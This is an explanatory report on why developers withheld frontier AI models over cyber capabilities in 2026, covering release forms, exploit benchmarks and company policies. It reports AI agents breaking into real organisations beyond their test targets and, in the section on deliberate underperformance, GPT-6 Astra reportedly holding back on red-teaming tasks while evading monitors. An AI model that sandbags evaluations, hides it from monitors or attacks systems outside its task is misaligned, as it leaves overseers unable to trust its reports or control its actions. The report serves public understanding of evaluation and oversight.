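# Withholding an AI model because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and what this means for products built on the same base model

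## Base models, products and the ways of releasing them

Some AI models can find software flaws, write working attacks on them, or carry out the steps of an intrusion. This ability is usually called cyber capability. Since April 2026, several companies that develop the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have withheld certain models, or certain functions of a model, from the public because of it. Withholding the capability is complicated because developers train one large network at great expense and then make a series of products from it. A later product may therefore have the same capability that led the company to withhold an earlier one.

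### From base model to product

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a program feeds the network text and computer code, has it predict what comes next, and corrects the weights slightly after each prediction. The network can learn skills this way without being trained specifically for them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports an early example: GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could also crudely translate, summarise and answer questions about a passage. The network at the end of pretraining is called the base model. It does little except continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since its training text contains both patterns.

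Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model is made. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers make an assistant by rewarding helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. They reward finished jobs, such as a program that passes its tests, to make an agent that works through many steps on its own.

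It is hard to say in general how much of a model's skill comes from its base model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, although more computing power in pretraining also continues to help. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic never explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview for security work, and its skill was a by-product of better coding, reasoning and autonomy. Such general improvements can come from either pretraining or post-training. Training specifically for security can then add more skill. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and claims that it beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even where Astra does not refuse, according to a company statement reported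 in *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). If OpenAI's own benchmarks hold up, the two models differ in skill as well as in which requests they refuse.

A product adds ordinary software around the trained model. This software includes standing instructions that the user normally does not see, tools such as web search or a command line, and some of the safeguards, meaning measures that stop people from misusing a capability. These safeguards include account checks, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate systems that read requests or outputs and block or reroute the risky ones. Other safeguards, such as trained refusals, are in the weights themselves. Tools matter a good deal for security work. In a plain chat window, Mythos Preview could only have read a program's source code. Carlini and colleagues tested it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's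 coding agent, where it could also run the program and check whether suspected flaws were real.

One base can yield many products because each layer can change while the one beneath it stays the same. By August 2019, within months of GPT-2's release, OpenAI could list a code autocompleter, a conversational demonstration by the AI company Hugging Face and a public text-completion website that all ran on GPT-2 models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 into propaganda generators for four ideologies, to find out whether extremists could do the same. Such models and products are called derivatives, a term that covers any model or product made from an existing model or its base by further training, changing the safeguards, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

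### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, such as crashing a machine or reading its files. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. The software's maintainers respond with a patch, a corrected version that users must install. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that only some users have patched, and the patch gap is the time during which the remaining machines stay exposed.

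A flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that many programs use to read video files, shows why repair and attack begin with the same skill. FFmpeg's code labels the parts of each picture and reserves one label to mean "nothing here yet". The real labels in ordinary video never come near the reserved one, but a specially made file could make the two coincide, causing the program to write data in the wrong place and crash. The flaw had been there for 16 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview found it by reading the code. Finding a flaw this way requires noticing what the programmer silently assumed and how an outsider could break that assumption. That knowledge shows a maintainer which check to add and an attacker what sort of file to build, so security people call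 this kind of ability dual-use.

The two jobs differ after that, because an attacker still needs a working exploit and many flaws never lead to one. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) treat exploit-writing as a separate ability in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, and they name Mythos Preview's strength in it as a main reason Anthropic did not release the model generally. Mythos Preview's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

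That suggests a developer might keep a model's ability to find flaws and remove its ability to exploit them, but the two are unlikely to separate cleanly. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and should be fixed before others, and Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's gains in patching and exploiting to the same underlying improvements. Even a published fix can help attackers as well as defenders. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a patch shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was, and machines that have not installed it remain vulnerable.

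### Forms of release

A developer with a finished model has more choices than publishing it or locking it away. Four forms recur in the events of 2026.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected partners (restricted access) | Users whom the developer or a government has vetted | Access; partners keep what they have already learned |
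| Public access with safeguards (general release) | Any paying or registered user | Access, and the terms of access; users keep the outputs |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing |

Whether a company can reverse a release depends on where the model's weights are. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview through hosted services, its own and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it can end that access by closing their accounts. A company that serves the public from its own machines can likewise tighten a classifier or withdraw a product overnight. However, it cannot undo the discovery of a flaw that someone has already used the model to find, or take back outputs that someone has saved to train another model.

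Developers lose even this limited control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers cannot revise their design and training choices after such a release and can barely trace the versions that spread from it. It recommends that developers planning an open-weight release consider beforehand what the model could do without its safeguards, because testing it with them in place understates the risk.

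Weights can also leak before the developer means to release them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Weights can just as easily be stolen when a model is only used internally, and internal use has some risks of its own. Anthropic has limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* raises the possibility that companies will routinely keep their best models for themselves. Internal use, the least visible form of release, would then cover the most capable systems.

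### Two senses of "withheld"

Writers use "withheld" for two different arrangements. Anthropic kept the whole of Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so the public also went without its coding and scientific abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and restricted only its advanced cyber functions. Ordinary Astra users therefore use a model that OpenAI judged capable of dangerous cyber work, with safeguards to block their access to that capability. Evidence that a safeguard can fail bears directly on Astra, but much less on Mythos Preview, because there was no public product built on its weights to misuse.

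Coverage of Anthropic's latest announcement has also blurred the distinction between withholding a finished model and delaying the training of the next one. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which news reports described as announcing a six-week delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the delay to the release of a finished model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* separates two measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because, Amodei said, its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and this is the six-week delay. Only the pause withholds a model, since one that has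 not gone through pretraining does not yet exist. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot check the training delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old date and the new one. The objection is fair, though the blogger also believes that the date did move, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

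### The precedent of GPT-2

Developers had called language models too risky to release before Mythos Preview. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version, of about 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the model's fluent text maliciously. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such systems. In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions before they came out. OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could decide when to release a version but could not withdraw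 it afterwards.

Critics doubted that the timing mattered. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staged release was of little use because the work was "very easily replicable", though she allowed that it might set a precedent. The evidence supports her point about replication. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Other developers released larger language models before November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, mainly to give the field one complete trial of a staged release. Delaying the full model also held back little. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public.

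By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence for or against the delay, because the feared harm may never have been likely and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Some observers had dismissed the episode as publicity, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* suggests that Anthropic's announcement was partly publicity too, while granting that the caution may be justified. However, OpenAI in 2019 was forecasting what people might do with convincing text, whereas Anthropic in 2026 could point to specific flaws in widely used software, some of which the maintainers had already patched.

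### Events from April to November 2026

The dates of the July, August and September incidents and of the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The dates of Anthropic's prospectus and autumn models come from Tech Trenches.

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to the partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software.
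- **9 June:** Anthropic presents Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a public and a restricted version of one model.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face.
- **30 July:** Anthropic discloses that Claude models broke into three organisations during evaluations.
- **5 August:** News emerges that Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a misconfigured security test.
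- **3 September:** OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, with its advanced cyber functions restricted.
- **12 September:** Amodei calls for a slower pace of development in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- **18 September:** Google reports that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May.
- **22 September:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5.
- **28 September:** OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.
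- **6 October:** Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals, to three tiers of access.
- **26 October:** Anthropic's prospectus discloses a delay in pretraining a new base model.
- **5 November:** OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers.
- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.
- **30 November:** Amodei discloses the pause in general releases of new frontier models.

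## How a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws is measured

Developers decide whether to withhold a model based largely on tests that they, government institutes and security firms run before release. In a typical test, the model works as an agent on an isolated computer, with a task and the ordinary tools of a security researcher. A program or a human expert then checks the result. The score depends on both the model's skill and how the testers set up the task.

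### Setting up a test

Testers first need a version of the model that will attempt the tasks. The public version refuses many hacking tasks, so a low score might reflect its refusals rather than a lack of ability. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it changes during post-training. For GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, OpenAI gave two checkpoints to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One was close to the launch version, and the other refused fewer cyber requests. When the launch version refused a task, the American testers used the other one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra with the access given to approved defenders, not for the version ordinary users get.

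Next, the testers set a budget, usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets the model try more approaches and recover from its mistakes. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the testers multiplied the budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. The model's tools also affect its score.

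Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, describes the model's scores as a lower bound. Better prompts, further fine-tuning or longer runs might raise them.

The testers must also define success. Many plant a flag in the target, which is a secret string that the model can read only by breaking in. They then decide how many attempts to allow. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt (margin of error about 16 points) and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough (about 13 points). The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, and the lower one when a failed attempt would alert the target.

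Automatic scoring can also go wrong. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in the engines that run web pages' code in Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI found that the public scoring program often could not trace a crash to the right flaw, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI therefore added an AI agent to check the cause of each crash.

### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym tests whether a model can find a known flaw in software. In each of its 1,507 tasks, which come from real open-source projects, the model receives a general description of a weakness and has one attempt to reproduce it by making the program fail in the way described. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 67%. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on its own testing software. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) shows the same 16-point lead but cautions that nobody had independently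 verified the company's figures. The lead probably understates the difference that worried Anthropic, because CyberGym does not measure the ability to write exploits, which was a main reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

Tests of this kind also become less useful as models improve. Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions, of which Anthropic ran 35. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved them all. According to *Section 3*, an online guide to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough. Testers call such a test saturated, meaning that it can establish a minimum level of skill but cannot measure the difference between two strong models. OpenAI retired two of its own cyber tests for the same reason before it published Astra's results.

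AISI estimates, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI could not say precisely by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even within the limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI sets to keep results comparable over time.

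### Developing exploits

ExploitBench and ExploitGym start where CyberGym stops. Both give the model a known flaw and ask it to build a working attack.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description, the patch, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. A grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to making the engine run whatever code the attacker chooses. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw, and Astra earned full marks for a flaw if any attempt reached the final stage.

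Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. Under the scoring rule, this means it built a complete exploit at least once for every flaw, though many attempts may have failed. The target was also V8 alone, without the further barriers a browser puts around it.

OpenAI doubted that the score measured skill alone. The flaws and their fixes were public, so Astra's training data might have included accounts of them, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to build an exploit from the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a different V8 flaw and broke in with that one. OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and exploited two zero-days,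 which it could not have memorized because no public account of them existed. Familiarity with older V8 exploits probably still helped, but a human specialist would draw on the same knowledge.

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench and has a stricter rule for success. Its 869 challenges involve ordinary C and C++ programs, the Linux kernel and V8. The model starts with more help, an input that already triggers the flaw, but gets no credit for partial progress. It must retrieve a flag from a remote machine, and an AI judge must confirm that the attack used the intended flaw. Under that rule, Astra's switch to a remembered flaw would not have counted. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, so it failed more than half of the challenges, although its ExploitBench result alone might suggest that it can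 exploit any known flaw.

Anthropic also uses both tests and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on each. Comparisons between companies are less reliable than those within one company, because each company runs the tests with its own testing software and may adjust the scoring. OpenAI updated its ExploitBench scoring and testing software between the system cards for Sol and Astra, which raised scores slightly.

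Testers can also avoid contamination by using unpublished material. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets inspired by software in the company's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 targets and Sol into one. In SRE-Bench, which is built from 19 privately written programs, the model must work out how software functions without seeing its source code. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. Astra's SRE-Bench score is already close to the maximum, so Sandbox Bench has more room to measure a stronger model.

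### Simulated attacks on networks

Breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover when a step fails. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test that the security firm Irregular built around whole attack scenarios, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence. Testers measure the ability to combine tasks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines and planted weaknesses.

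AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

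The published counts of complete attacks differ, including for the same model:

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 | AISI, first report |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | AISI, later report |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | OpenAI, system card |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | AISI, later report |

AISI attributes the higher count for Mythos Preview to the newer checkpoint, and adds that a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable even without a new release. It gives no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's count. The reports may cover different runs or checkpoints, but with only ten attempts, chance could also explain the whole difference. A model that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run would complete the range one to three times in about three-quarters of ten-attempt tests.

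The rise from three to six completions for Mythos Preview is not conclusive by itself either, because two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the two results make a real improvement likely. The average number of steps completed is better for comparing models than the number of complete attacks, because it also uses information from failed attempts.

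No one defends either range. The tests don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and the ranges lack some security software that companies commonly use. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

Other tests give some idea of how much the absence of defenders matters. One of OpenAI's 15 range scenarios temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed that scenario and two of its predecessors failed. However, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds once in 16 trials, so a pass can include up to 15 failures, which most real defenders would notice. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra's average success rate on Irregular's scenarios rose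 to 59%, 32 points above Sol's, but that it scored 52% for evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. If Astra has become better at breaking in but hardly better at hiding, a range without defenders will exaggerate its progress.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders, and researchers have begun to build ranges that include them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets a defending AI agent against the attacking one. Most ranges also rely on a few networks that experts designed by hand. To address this, *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a system that generated 1,148 ranges automatically. The leading models were much better at the early stages of an attack than at continuing from machine to machine.

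### Expert-led work on real software

Some testers have a model search for flaws in software that people use. Anthropic had Mythos Preview search every major operating system and web browser, and it found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control. The maintainers have patched these flaws, which is good evidence that they were real. But a count of flaws does not show how often the model failed or how many flaws it missed, so it is hard to compare models this way.

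OpenAI's experts ran a more controlled trial of Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened with extra protections against attack. They gave Astra the source code, common research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents in parallel. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack let a web page run commands on the computer, outside the sandbox that normally confines a page's code. Astra also went from an ordinary account on the operating system to full control within 12 hours.

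GPT-5.5 could spend days pursuing flaws in hardened software and found promising leads, but it never produced a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI attributed this to the model's poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort. Astra succeeded at the same kind of work, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to place it at the company's highest level of cyber risk.

Irregular's tests were less alarming in one respect, because Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. It also solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Overall, it solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI and Irregular may both be right, because they tested different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI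 Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that companies do not agree on what counts as good security practice. OpenAI is withholding the product names and attack details while the maintainers work on repairs, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well protected its targets were.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All these tests depend on the model trying to succeed. A model that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) would get a misleadingly low score. On 5 November 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on AI safety research tasks such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

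OpenAI already had reason to expect its monitors to perform poorly. Before the release, its researchers had told Astra to answer some questions badly and avoid detection. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment tested whether Astra could hide its underperformance when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. The November report suggests that Astra sometimes holds back without being told to, at least on some tasks.

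Sandbagging hardly weakens the case that Astra is dangerous, because a model cannot fake breaking into a browser. If Astra also held back in OpenAI's cyber tests, its real ability would be higher than its scores indicate. The problem is more serious for a model that scores just below the developer's threshold for restricting it, because the developer may release it based on a score that is too low. Testers can reduce this risk by comparing several checkpoints, using different kinds of task and investigating unusually poor results, but none of these methods would expose a model that held back consistently.

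### From a test score to harm

A high score on a well-designed test is good evidence that a model can do a particular kind of work under particular conditions, but much weaker evidence of how much damage would follow if the public could use the model. The damage also depends on who would misuse it, which systems they could reach, how quickly the systems' owners install patches, and whether defenders notice the attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists how test performance relates to real risk among the industry's unanswered questions.

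A test with the safeguards off shows what an attacker might gain if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights, not what an ordinary user could obtain from the finished product. The developer needs separate tests of the safeguards to find out how likely they are to fail.

Still, the abilities these tests measure do work outside them. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents were running ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July. They were supposed to attack the test's own targets. The incident proves that models at this level can get into at least some real networks that nobody prepared for them. It does not show how often they would succeed, or how much more often criminals would succeed with their help.

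## How a test result becomes a decision to withhold

When a model gets a high test score, people at the company must decide whether the score is high enough to matter, which safeguards would make a release acceptable, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for these decisions. Only OpenAI's policy includes thresholds for cyber capability, yet Anthropic withheld its model more completely.

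### OpenAI's thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cyber capability, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

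| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Protect the model from theft; have safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
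| Critical | Either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are strict enough; keep safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release |

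A model at the High level would let attackers do much more of what they already do. A criminal group that can manage ten break-ins a month because it has few skilled members might manage hundreds. At the Critical level, OpenAI expects a new kind of threat, in which a single attacker could use previously unknown exploits to get into military or industrial systems. OpenAI also lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. A model that can break into hardened systems might also escape the computers on which OpenAI trains and tests it, which helps explain why OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

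Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as an investigation by human experts. The scores do not bind the group, which also considers how reliable the tests were. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

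OpenAI may also loosen its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It points out that a model could help human attackers enormously before it automated their work. The post still treats cyber misuse as a relatively small danger when the developer hosts the model, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse occurred, and the developer could then withdraw the model. That argument is weaker for a model that writes exploits, since an attacker who has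 a working exploit no longer needs the model.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns cyber capability. The policy deals with catastrophic risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic may think that most cyberattacks, even very expensive ones, fall short of that. The policy does cover cybersecurity in another way, because Anthropic has to keep attackers from stealing its models' weights.

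The policy also leaves more to the company's discretion than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that approach with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in one situation, when it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

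Anthropic can always do more than the policy requires. It clarified this in a revision that took effect on 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway.

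### Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Under that policy, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

Early signs in training led Anthropic to expect a strong model, but it decided to withhold the model only later. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic's testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give access only to selected partners, for defensive work.

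Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview until its safeguards improved. It was concerned that attackers would benefit from broad access and that the safeguards could not yet reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming, less dangerous Opus model and eventually to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview widely. Its announcement gave no measurable standard for when the safeguards would be good enough. Anthropic was also discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials, though it presented the decision to withhold it as its own.

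Readers disagreed about the footnote. In the online discussion *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*, a commenter objected to the view that the policy had failed to control the release, suggesting that Anthropic might have meant only that the model posed a specific danger outside the policy's scope. Both views can be correct. Anthropic may have applied the policy exactly as written, but the policy did not cover the ability that worried the company most.

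Anthropic may also have broken a rule that did apply. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it must publish an analysis of how the new model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic published this analysis late. It appeared in the system card of 7 April, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The argument depends on whether early access for partners counts as public deployment. Even if it does, the rule only required Anthropic to publish the analysis on time and did not restrict whether it could offer the model.

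### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at High and not at Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its framework, OpenAI could release a High model with adequate safeguards against misuse. It added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and it improved its protection against universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different requests.

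Even with those safeguards, Sol itself refused 59% of requests for forbidden cyber help in tests with jailbreaks, according to figures OpenAI published later. Other safeguards might have blocked some of the rest, so the figure does not show how often an attacker would have succeeded. But it does show that OpenAI can consider the safeguards on a High model adequate even when the model often fails to refuse. OpenAI's announcements in August and September explain Sol's status through the framework alone and do not mention any restriction requested by the US government.

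### Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI began moving Astra to isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools, and tightened the protection of its weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. It paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the rest continue.

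OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a broader slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. The uncertainty about Astra was only part of the reason. OpenAI had begun the two-week pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra.

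OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It could reply that the duty to halt began only with the designation, by which time it considered the safeguards adequate. But on that reading, OpenAI decides when the duty begins, and the rule will never stop any work if OpenAI always makes the designation after the safeguards are ready.

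OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it used the 2025 thresholds.

The designation also required some interpretation. A Critical model is one that can exploit "many" hardened, critical systems, but OpenAI's announcement described one hardened browser, one hardened operating system and two zero-days in Chrome's code engine. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. A stricter reader could have concluded that OpenAI had not yet shown enough. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, at least when deciding which level applied.

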